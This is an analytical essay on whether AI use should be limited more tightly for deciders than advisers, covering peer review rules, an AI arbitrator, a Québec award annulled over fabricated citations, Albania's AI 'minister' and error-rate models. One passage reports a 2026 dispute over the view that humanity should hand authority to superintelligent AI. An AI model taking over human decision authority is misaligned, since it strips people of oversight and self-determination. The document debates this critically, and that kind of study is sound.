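Applicants have some freedom, but much less than authors at ICML. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) lets them use AI in limited ways to reduce administrative work, and reminds reviewers that they may not use it for their critiques. Since the deadline of 25 September 2025, NIH has refused to consider applications that AI substantially developed, in whole or in part, because it does not regard them as the applicant's original ideas. If NIH detects the AI use after awarding a grant, it may refer the case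 for a finding of research misconduct, according to the University of Rochester. NIH published further reminders about AI in June 2026, and University of Maine's *New NIH Guidance on Use of AI* (2026) presents them as an addition to the 2025 rule. NIH does not seem to have lifted the restrictions on applicants or reviewers since.

NIH is therefore stricter with its reviewers than with its applicants, but it limits both. It limits applicants partly because of the volume of applications, which led it to cap submissions. But requiring original ideas would make sense even if every applicant submitted only one proposal, because NIH funds researchers partly for what their applications show about their thinking.

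### Why restrict an adviser like a decider?

Perhaps reviewers are in effect decision-makers, though they look like advisers. The EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself a decision if the bank draws strongly on it, and editors draw strongly on reviews. In Sharma and colleagues' data from ICLR, the odds of acceptance were about 28 times as high when a paper's average score was one point higher, so three or four reviewers together come close to deciding whether a paper is accepted.

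This would preserve the simple rule that people with more power face tighter limits, but it does not fit the facts at ICML. Area chairs have more influence than any single reviewer, yet the conference gave them no specific limits on AI. An institution worried mainly about power would have restricted area chairs first.

**Confidentiality** explains much of the difference between the rules for authors and reviewers. Authors own their unpublished papers and may give them to any program they like, but reviewers must keep them confidential. This reason has nothing to do with who decides. It justifies the bans on uploading manuscripts that are common in medicine, and it justifies letting authors waive the limit. But reviewers can now use tools that keep data private, which removes most of the concern. Confidentiality also can't fully explain Policy B, which lets reviewers give a model the whole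 paper but forbids them to ask it what is wrong with the paper. Area chairs handle the same confidential papers.

The independence of reviewers' opinions better explains that part of Policy B. An editor asks several people because each will notice different things and make different mistakes. If they all consult the same model, the editor gets something closer to one opinion repeated. ChatGPT accounted for about half of the tools that ICML reviewers named. Authors have no comparable duty to differ from one another, and area chairs read the reviews after the reviewers have formed their views, so independence could also explain why chairs have more freedom.

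The experiment offers a rough test of this. Averaging a paper's scores partly cancels out reviewers' separate mistakes but not their shared ones. If AI had made reviewers err together, the papers' average scores would probably have spread further apart under Policy B. Instead, their standard deviation was slightly lower, at 0.72 compared with 0.74 under Policy A. This is weak evidence, because a model's tendency to give middling scores would hide the effect, and Policy B forbade the uses most likely to cause it.

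Independence doesn't explain the ban on summaries very well, though, or the objections of reviewers who would refuse even a flawless model. These reviewers seem to care about a promise to the author that a qualified peer has read the work. ICML requires reviewers to read the whole main text and summarise it from their own understanding. One respondent said it was only fair to give other people's papers the reading they would want for their own. On this view a review is more like an affidavit than a judgment, because an editor wants to know what this particular expert thought.

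AAAI could add an AI review without breaking this promise because nobody presented that review as a peer's opinion. The promise also explains the difference between the rules for authors and reviewers better than power does. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and readers can check it. But they have to trust that a reviewer who calls a paper important did the thinking behind that judgment. NIH similarly wants evidence of applicants' own ideas, so it limits their use of AI.

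None of these reasons justifies a ban on polishing. A reviewer can use a private tool to correct the grammar of a finished review without revealing the paper, copying anyone's opinion or skipping the reading. The best argument for the ban is enforcement. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that once a conference allows polishing, it can no longer use certain detection tools to catch people who delegated the whole review. But more than a fifth of the Policy A reviewers in the survey used a model anyway, so the ban seems to burden honest reviewers most.

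The promise can also conflict with accuracy. In one experiment at a machine-learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified an error that the organisers had planted, while GPT-4 could find some errors of this kind, according to Kim and colleagues. Authors who care about being right may prefer a reviewer who uses such a check. A reviewer can serve both aims by reading the paper and writing down a judgment before asking a model what the review has missed. Colombia's Constitutional Court looked for the same order in its ChatGPT ruling. ICML could require this order in its rules and apply them to area chairs, who can otherwise leave to a model the judgment that their reviewers had to make themselves.

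## AI as arbitrator and as minister

Peer reviewers only advise editors, who can overrule them. In autumn 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI system that drafts binding decisions, and Albania's government gave an AI system the title of minister.

An arbitrator can settle a dispute in place of a court because both sides, often two companies or a company and its customer, have agreed to it. The arbitrator has no power over anyone else, but the decision, called an award, is very hard to overturn. A US court may set aside an award only if it is "completely irrational" or shows "manifest disregard of the law", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025).

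The losing party has less chance of correcting an arbitrator's mistake than a trial judge's, which is a reason to restrict arbitrators' use of AI more tightly than judges'. But an arbitrator's power comes from the parties, so perhaps the parties may also agree to let AI do part of the job.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers arbitrations, opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 to construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It had trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, as Mondaq's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases* explains. Both parties must agree to use it, before or after a dispute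 arises. If one refuses, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator.

Each side submits its arguments, its evidence and the law it relies on. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes what follows:

| Stage | What the AI writes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summaries of the claims, exhibits and law | The parties, who can correct them |
| The case as a whole | Summaries of the case, positions and key issues, with a timeline | The parties, whose comments go to the human arbitrator |
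| Key issues | Summaries and then an analysis of each issue | The human arbitrator only |
| Award | A proposed award | The human arbitrator, who revises and issues it |

The parties can therefore correct the system if it misstates their claim, but they never see its analysis or draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or barely changed it. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators could become reviewers of the system's output, and automation bias would make them poor reviewers. An arbitrator could guard against this by reading the file and writing down a view before opening the analysis, but nothing in the published procedure requires it. As with insurers' doctors, it would help to know how often arbitrators reject the system's proposed result.

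The American Arbitration Association advertises awards from its AI arbitrator as 20 to 25 percent faster and 35 to 45 percent cheaper, but these figures are weak evidence. The association had already published the speed figure three weeks before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, and attributed it to "early testing". By March 2026 the system had not yet produced an award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so the savings cannot have come from finished cases. No count of completed awards seems to have appeared since. The association has also projected that a small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, as Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports. That would be a cut of 40 to 50 percent, about twice the advertised one.

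Quinn Emanuel attributes the slow start partly to the need for both sides' consent. Once a dispute has begun, a builder who expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster award, and many of the contracts now in dispute must date from before the launch. The slow start is therefore weak evidence of whether the construction industry trusts AI.

The association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to model how an arbitrator might analyse a case. It needs only one party's submission, and its result is not binding. A lawyer could use it to test several versions of an argument and file the one that does best, which is not possible with a human arbitrator. If the case then goes to the AI arbitrator, the system may draft an award based on a submission tailored to it.

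### An award annulled in Québec

Arbitration bodies in London, Stockholm, Vienna, China and the United States have issued guidelines on AI. Under the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines, arbitrators should not delegate any part of their personal mandate to an AI tool. The guidelines also require arbitrators to disclose reliance on AI output from outside the case record if it influences their understanding of the case, according to Law360's *2026 Int'l Arbitration Trends*. Such guidelines are mostly advice unless the parties adopt them.

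A court enforced the rule against delegation on 22 April 2026. Centre de Santé Osman, which provides accommodation for adults, and the association that represents it had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from Santé Québec, the province's health authority. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because it came after a 90-day deadline in the contract. The court decisions and scholarly works central to his reasoning did not exist. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court of Québec annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

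Sheehan held that Jeanniot had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*). People who choose an arbitrator may expect that person to decide. Sheehan reasoned that lawyers must verify their sources, but a decision-maker who uses AI has stricter duties, because a decision is legitimate only if the decision-maker supplied the reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* sets out this reasoning and adds that he did not ban AI. An award can stand despite a few bad citations or AI help with the drafting, if the arbitrator checked what mattered.

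Judge Sheehan agreed with Jeanniot on a central legal question, rejecting Osman's argument that the 90-day deadline was unlawful and finding it a valid part of the contract, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*. Sheehan still annulled the award. The commentary on the Wolters Kluwer blog suggests that Jeanniot might have decided differently had he checked his sources, which is possible, since the new arbitrator may still have to settle when the 90 days began. But real sources would apparently have led Jeanniot to the same conclusion about the deadline's validity, so the annulment rests more on authority than on error.

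The judge could infer delegation because the sources were fake. An arbitrator who let a better program write the whole award, with real citations, would have delegated more and left less evidence. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell. In court, the judge may have questioned witnesses or pressed the lawyers at a hearing, so the parties have seen some of the judge's thinking. In a documents-only arbitration, they may see none of the arbitrator's thinking before the award.

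### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

John LaPaglia tried to set aside an American award on similar grounds, but with less clear evidence. He had claimed that Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, broke competition law and that he paid $3,266.72 too much for games as a result. Michael Saydah, an arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association, heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers and rejected them all in January 2025. The association's AI arbitrator did not yet exist.

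LaPaglia petitioned a federal court in California that April. He objected to the joint hearing and to the exclusion of evidence, and alleged that Saydah had outsourced his role to AI. The petition quotes passages of the award, including one about horror elements in the children's game Roblox, that cite no source and match nothing in the record. LaPaglia also said in the petition that Saydah had told the parties he used AI to write articles and wanted to decide quickly because he had a trip to the Galápagos Islands, according to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI*. A law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI wrote the Roblox paragraph, and the answer leaned towards AI.

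That last item is nearly worthless as evidence, since chatbots are unreliable at recognising AI text. The unsupported facts are better evidence, but people also write down things they half remember. Valve replied that one paragraph of a 27-page award proved nothing. It added that an arbitrator had recently penalised the lawyer who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration for filing citations that AI had made up, and that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces both sides' arguments.

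LaPaglia's legal argument was stronger than his evidence. The contract promised "a neutral arbitrator" who would give written reasons, so he argued that the parties expected a human to do the reasoning. He compared the case with one in which an appeal court threw out an award because a member of the panel had lied about his qualifications. The court did not make the losing side prove how far the impostor had influenced the other members, since nobody could tell. If judges treated AI the same way, a party would have to prove only that the arbitrator had let an AI take part in deciding, not that it had changed the result.

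No court has ruled on that argument. On 9 December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. Federal courts can hear a challenge to an award between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and Saydah had awarded LaPaglia nothing. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June. LaPaglia does not seem to have appealed, so the award stands, and nobody has established whether Saydah used AI.

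The rule on jurisdiction makes it hard for consumers with small claims to bring this kind of challenge in federal court, however good their evidence. They would have to go to state court, which would probably cost more than the claim is worth. Even so, Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) reports that challenges to awards are increasing because of AI.

### What the parties agreed to

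A party who agreed to the association's AI procedure has no obvious ground for LaPaglia's complaint, even though AI plainly drafts the award. Consent can therefore change how much an arbitrator may delegate. A litigant cannot change a judge's duties by consenting, because the judge's power comes from the state and affects people outside the case, for instance through precedent. The waiver ICML offered to authors is closer to arbitration than to judging.

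The quality of that consent varies. LaPaglia agreed to arbitrate by accepting Steam's subscriber agreement, which few customers are likely to have read and none could have negotiated. A large contractor could likewise require the AI procedure in every subcontract, and a small electrical firm that needed the work would sign. The association could protect such firms by accepting only agreements made after a dispute has begun, but that would make the procedure even rarer. The EU's AI Act treats a system meant to help arbitrators reach binding awards as high-risk, whatever the parties have signed.

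Parties who want a human arbitrator can choose among many with different habits, while those who choose the AI arbitrator all get the same system. Gorer points out that this system may reproduce any bias in the awards the association used to train it. If past arbitrators tended to read a common payment clause in favour of general contractors, the draft in every case involving that clause may start from the same reading. The electrician who agreed to "AI" did not knowingly agree to that reading.

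The association insists that a human remains answerable, and that every award is the human arbitrator's own. It is less clear what consequences an arbitrator faces for signing a bad draft. American courts generally protect arbitrators from lawsuits over their awards, as they protect judges. Parties can avoid an arbitrator with a bad reputation, but awards are often confidential, so the reputation may not spread. Jeanniot's award, by contrast, was annulled in public, under his name, but the parties had to start again even though they had done nothing wrong.

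### Albania's minister

Albania has long had trouble with corruption in public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts. According to The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts*, tenders are a main gateway for nepotism and money laundering, and the country must fix this to join the EU. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the member of his new cabinet responsible for procurement. He said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

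The legal basis for this was a decree by President Bajram Begaj that appointed Rama prime minister and made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Rama therefore legally holds the office. Unlike a human minister, Diella cannot resign, face questions in parliament or go to prison.

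Diella had started work that January in a supportive role, guiding citizens to the right certificates on e-Albania, the government's online portal. Officials said it had helped issue about 36,600 documents, according to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*. As minister, Diella was to assess every bid independently, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama said that procurement decisions would move to it from the ministries step by step, but he did not make clear how much human oversight it would have or what recourse a losing bidder would have.

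Gazmend Bardhi, an opposition politician, called Diella's appointment potentially unconstitutional. In October 2025, BISI's *The Future of AI Governance* judged it highly likely that the opposition would go to the Constitutional Court within three months. No ruling seems to have followed. A different case did go to court. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Anila Bisha, an actor, is suing the government because she says she never agreed to lend her face and voice to a minister. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up* reports that corruption investigations have also reached people who created Diella. No contract that Diella awarded on its own seems to have become public.

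Courts keep AI away from judgments partly because they trust human judges more, while Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, offered AI a deciding role because people did not trust human officials. Nobody can bribe a program with cash, but people write the tender before any bid arrives, and they can demand, say, ten years' experience with a machine that only one company owns. A program working correctly would then apply the rigged criteria. People also choose the program's settings and control its data. The investigations of the Albanian program's creators suggest that moving a decision into software can shift the opportunity for corruption to the people who run the software, who are harder for the public to watch than a minister.

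Companies bidding for Albanian contracts never agreed to let Diella judge them. Their consent could hardly give it authority anyway, since taxpayers have as much at stake as bidders. Its authority would have to come from appointment, but the decree appointed Rama, not Diella. If officials simply followed Diella's assessments, it would in practice be making the decisions under Rama's name, much as a credit agency in effect decides who gets a loan when banks always follow its scores. Rama could then claim credit for clean tenders and blame the software for bad ones, although the decree gives him no such excuse.

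### The dispute of November 2026

A much larger version of this question divided AI companies in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, and that refusing to hand over other decisions would be just as hard to defend.

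Mills cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei had told the *New York Times* that people would really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, though society would need time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, he imagined one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to their own view of what to reward in people, perhaps derived from human values. Mills also described an old company slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that presented a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

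Executives at rival companies objected without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, called the expectation of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" and added that not everyone who expects one thinks it would be good. Elon Musk, for example, predicts that people will become "like pet Labradors", but he is hardly recommending it.

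Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in "efficiency or security" would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes handing government to AI, but thinks letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software is clearly desirable in many cases (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). He accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with him (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, 2026). Amodei did not address his earlier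 remarks (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, 2026).

All these companies compete, and Anthropic had gone public only a week before, so each side had reasons to sound reassuring. Their positions are closer than the headlines suggest, since nobody quoted in the dispute publicly defended rule by AI.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task works for a cancer drug, because a regulator and a patient can still refuse it. It works less well for decisions that people in hospitals and offices have already begun to share with software. Estimating how many days of rehabilitation an injured man needs looks like a life-critical task, but it is a ruling for him if his insurance ends when those days run out. A better test might be whether the output binds somebody who has not agreed to it and cannot easily get it changed. Wang and Altman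 don't say which decisions would amount to a handover, so their remarks don't help with such cases either.

Pope Leo XIV has emphasized responsibility. His encyclical of May 2026, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, says that AI systems do not judge good and evil or "bear responsibility for consequences", according to BizNewsAsia's *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence* (2026). On 30 October he told AI scientists that giving such systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, as Catholic World News reported. Oversight is a weaker requirement than a human decision, because a doctor who signs an insurer's refusals in seconds is overseeing them in some sense, as is an arbitrator who signs a draft he has skimmed.

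The Pope's warning about personhood fits Albania fairly well. Begaj's decree kept a human responsible, but Rama presented Diella as a colleague who could not be bribed, which invited people to hold the AI responsible instead. The American Arbitration Association has done something similar on a smaller scale by calling its drafting program an arbitrator, though it tells people who ask that the program isn't one.

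## Does the risk of error justify stricter limits on deciders?

People who want stricter limits on deciders often start from the fact that fewer people get a chance to catch a decider's mistakes. If a lawyer files a bad AI draft, the opponent and the judge can still challenge or reject it, but if an arbitrator signs one, the losing side has almost no way to correct it. So even if a tool makes the same mistakes for everyone, more of them will survive in decisions than in arguments.

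### How often a mistake stands

The chance that a mistake stands is the error rate multiplied by the chance that each later check misses it:

chance a mistake stands = e × m₁ × m₂ × ...

Here e is the error rate, m₁ is the chance that the first check misses an error, and m₂ is the chance that the second check misses an error the first check missed.

In a hypothetical example, an AI tool puts a serious mistake into 5 percent of the arguments a lawyer drafts with it. The opponent catches 60 percent of these mistakes and the judge catches 60 percent of the rest, so a mistake stands in 0.8 percent of cases (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4). If a judge uses the tool for decisions, also with a 5 percent error rate, the main check is an appeal. Suppose the loser appeals in 20 percent of cases and the appeal court catches half of the mistakes it sees. Appeals then catch only 10 percent of the judge's mistakes,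 and 4.5 percent of decisions stay wrong (0.05 × 0.9). To match the lawyer's 0.8 percent, the judge would have to bring the error rate before appeal down to about 0.9 percent.

The formula counts mistakes but doesn't account for how serious they are. A false citation that the judge catches wastes a few hours of the other side's time, while a wrong order can leave somebody without a home. This makes the case for caution with deciders stronger than the percentages alone suggest.

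Nobody knows the real percentages, though. James Williams, who works at a New York appeal court, points out in *From Process to Evidence* that a tool's risk depends on how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice. Existing studies of legal AI measure only how often particular tools fail, at one point in time. He cites a finding that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries, but there is no comparable figure for how many of those answers a careful lawyer or judge would catch. New York's rules nevertheless treat careful review as enough protection.

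### When nobody argues back

The lawyer's low figure depends on having an opponent, and many American cases have none. If a person sued over a debt does not respond, the court can enter a default judgment, which gives the creditor what it asked for. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When they don't respond, court staff are the only check, and they spend about four minutes on each case verifying more than a dozen legal requirements.

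The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys old debts. In 4 percent, a major defect should have prevented judgment, for example because the company had sued too late. In another 10 percent, the company should have received less money. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough to bar judgment, and the court rejected none of them.

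Six cases are too few to estimate a catch rate, but they suggest that it was low. With an absent opponent and a hurried court, the formula gives the creditor's lawyer almost the same share of uncorrected mistakes as the judge in the invented example. Most of the people who made these mistakes were presumably not using AI, but the researchers expect debt buyers to file more cases as they adopt it. A rule that is strict with judges and relaxed with lawyers would miss this problem. The risk of error supports strict limits wherever later checks are missing, which sometimes includes limits on advocates.

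### Shared tools and repeated mistakes

Suppose now that the opponent and the judge both check the lawyer's argument with the model that wrote it. A model that overlooked a precedent while drafting will often overlook it again while checking. If the opponent and the judge each catch only 20 percent of the mistakes instead of 60, the share that stands rises from 0.8 to 3.2 percent. These numbers are also invented. Most of the lawyer's advantage over the judge disappears, although the number of checks is the same.

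Omissions are the most troublesome errors. Williams notes that a reader can look up an invented citation, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research, preferably with a different tool. A New York judge has complained that AI-generated filings ignore binding appeal decisions.

When a court gives all its judges the same tool, the tool can repeat the same error across many cases. In Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right about as often as the human judges, who disagreed with one another. But GPT-4.1 followed South Dakota's flexible standard in every run and broke Wyoming's fixed rule in every run, perhaps because it favoured the law of the state where the two friends lived, whatever the governing rule.

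Such disagreement is unpleasant for litigants but useful, because when two judges rule in opposite ways on similar facts, lawyers notice and an appeal court has a reason to step in. If every judge in Wyoming had relied on GPT-4.1, all of them would have made the same mistake and no conflict would have appeared. However, a court that finds a shared mistake can correct it everywhere at once. A court that adopts a common tool should keep running it on test cases with known answers, since it can't count on conflicting rulings to reveal a fault.

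### Partisan slant

Lawyers are supposed to be one-sided. If a homeowner's program values a leaking roof at $80,000 and the builder's program values it at $20,000, the judge hears both figures and knows why they differ. The two biases partly cancel out, but there is no opposing figure to offset a bias in the judge's own tool.

A judge could fix part of this by showing both sides what the tool produced and inviting comments before deciding. That would add a check where the formula has none, but few courts require it.

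Opposing slants also cancel only if the decider is not swayed too much by the better advocate. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, examined how easily advocates can persuade AI judges. Legal Futures quotes him as saying that "an overly persuadable judge is a bad judge" and that the extent of the persuasion he found was striking. A model that changes its answer when a case is argued better gives an advantage to whoever can pay for the best advocate. Human judges respond to good advocacy too, so the finding counts against AI only to the extent that the models are easier to sway. The finding matters in practice because the British government has announced AI legal assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales.

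### What human sign-off catches

Most institutions answer these worries by requiring human sign-off, but automation bias weakens that check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. The last factor is a problem for courts because, as the R Street Institute notes, lawyers face sanctions for AI errors while judges face few formal consequences.

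The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers experiments in which people received AI advice with an explanation of it. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, researchers found much weaker evidence of the bias or none.

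*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, and its results point in a similar direction. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of trials, and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, known as algorithm aversion. The percentages seem to cover all trials, including those with correct advice, so the share of wrong advice that people accepted must be larger than these percentages.

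Worledge and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a court's daily work. They built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks a debt case against seven legal requirements, recommends an answer on each, and highlights the lines in the file that support it. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen half used the assistant. These students averaged about 94 percent accuracy per requirement, compared with about 88 percent for the others, and took about a quarter less time.

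The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on some cases they accepted a wrong recommendation where students without the assistant had reached the right answer. Correct recommendations helped more often than wrong ones hurt. The assistant alone was more accurate than students without it on all seven requirements. Students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven, though these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

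This is good evidence that sign-off can work when the reviewer can check each answer against a highlighted line faster than she could find the answer herself. It is weaker evidence that sign-off works for court staff who have four minutes per file and have seen hundreds like it. It is also little evidence that sign-off works for a judge reviewing a draft on whether a parent is fit to have custody, because no line in the file settles that question.

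Officials outside the courts have also used algorithmic advice sensibly. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial (sample of 4,681) among child protection workers who choose which reports to investigate. Workers with access to an algorithm shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but did not follow its predictions mechanically. The trial measured harm to children, which is better evidence than a test score. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent, and the agency's surveillance of Black children decreased. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

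Judges seem more likely to ignore advice than to rely on it too much. American courts have long used scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. There is little evidence on whether the overrides make decisions better or worse. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas, so judges might respond differently to a language model that writes a fluent explanation.

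Overrides matter because a reviewer can add mistakes as well as remove them. For a yes-or-no decision, the error rate after review is

a × m + (1 − a) × o

where a is the AI's error rate, m is the chance that the reviewer misses a mistake, and o is the chance that she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes but wrongly overrides 2 percent of its correct answers. Review then lowers the error rate only from 5 to 4.4 percent. If a better AI is wrong in just 1 percent of cases, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 2.5 percent. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a safeguard that helps with a weak tool can do harm with a strong one.

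### If AI makes fewer mistakes than people

The formula gives the same result no matter who made the mistake, which is the strongest objection to using it against AI. The table below uses the invented example to compare a 5 percent error rate for a person working alone with a 2 percent rate for the same person using a better tool.

| Who makes the mistake | Stands at a 5% error rate | Stands at a 2% error rate | Improvement |
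|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, with separate checks by opponent and judge | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5 points |
| Lawyer, when opponent and judge use the same model | 3.2% | 1.3% | 1.9 points |
| Judge, with occasional appeals | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.7 points |

A good AI tool is most valuable to a judge for the same reason that a bad one is so dangerous there, which is the lack of later checks. Someone who cares only about error should therefore want to know whether the tool makes judges more accurate and, if it does, should be willing to let judges use AI more freely than lawyers.

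AI may already make fewer errors than judges on some tasks. In the car accident case, GPT-5 scored perfectly across 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions, while the federal judges scored 52 percent. Posner and Saran also report that three of the 31 judges in the war crimes experiment wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their own ruling. GPT-4o never did this in 100 runs. The judges in these experiments had about an hour and no law clerks, so they probably make fewer mistakes in real cases, though many real judges are also short of time and help.

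The usual reply is that the models were rigid and the judges were exercising judgment. Posner and Saran suspect that many of the judges in the car accident case thought Kansas's cap on damages was unfair to a badly injured woman. The law called for the cap in 46 percent of the files the judges received, but they applied it in only 31 percent. They departed from the law more often under South Dakota's flexible standard, which gave them some room to do so.

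GPT-4o's rigidity was hard to remove. When Posner and Saran told it to decide the war crimes appeal as a legal realist, a judge who takes the consequences of a ruling into account, it still upheld the conviction every time and merely added policy reasons. They also observe that it decided much as law students had in an earlier version of the experiment. They argue that anyone who thinks the model is a better judge than the professionals must think the same of the students.

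That argument has two weaknesses. The experiment tested only one part of a judge's job, so students may well apply a clear precedent more faithfully than judges do and still be worse at assessing witnesses, running a trial or noticing that a precedent no longer makes sense. Discretion also can't explain all of the judges' departures. If each version of the case counts equally, they followed Wyoming's rule only about 77 percent of the time, though it left them no choice, and South Dakota's standard about 45 percent of the time.

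The best support for the reply is that the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the experiment, because it violated the right to a jury trial. A model that applied the cap perfectly would have enforced a law that the state's highest court was about to reject. But the court removed the cap openly, for every later plaintiff, and gave reasons that other courts could examine. A trial judge who quietly picks Nebraska's law to avoid the cap helps one plaintiff, while the next plaintiff's outcome still depends on which judge she gets. Some of the human results that look wise may therefore just be inconsistent.

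Whether the risk of error justifies stricter limits therefore depends on what counts as a mistake. Where the law gives one answer, as it does on whether a creditor sued within four years, measured error rates reflect real mistakes, and they increasingly favour AI with a person checking it. The rates are much weaker evidence where the law leaves a choice, because a lawful decision can be counted as an error. Posner and Saran suggest letting AI resolve low-stakes disputes that depend on applying rules mechanically, subject to review by human judges.

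Predictions are a third case, because events can prove them wrong. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study of New York bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that a statistical model could cut jailing by 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the wider evidence as mixed, partly because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. One review of six tools that courts use for pretrial decisions found accuracy scores between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges can see things that the tools leave out, such as remorse, but they may also be swayed by things that shouldn't matter, such as their own tiredness.

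The risk of error justifies asking for more proof before a decider uses a tool than before an advocate does. If a court overestimates a tool's accuracy, it will let through many more mistakes by judges than by lawyers. The risk doesn't justify refusing a tool that has passed a fair test against the people who now do the work. New South Wales's ban on judges proofreading with AI is hard to defend on this ground, because a judge can compare the original and corrected versions line by line.

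### The cost of delay

A ban also has drawbacks even when it prevents no mistakes. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, about 82 percent of them in trial courts. It has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. A correct judgment on a land dispute is worth less to a farmer who has waited years for it.

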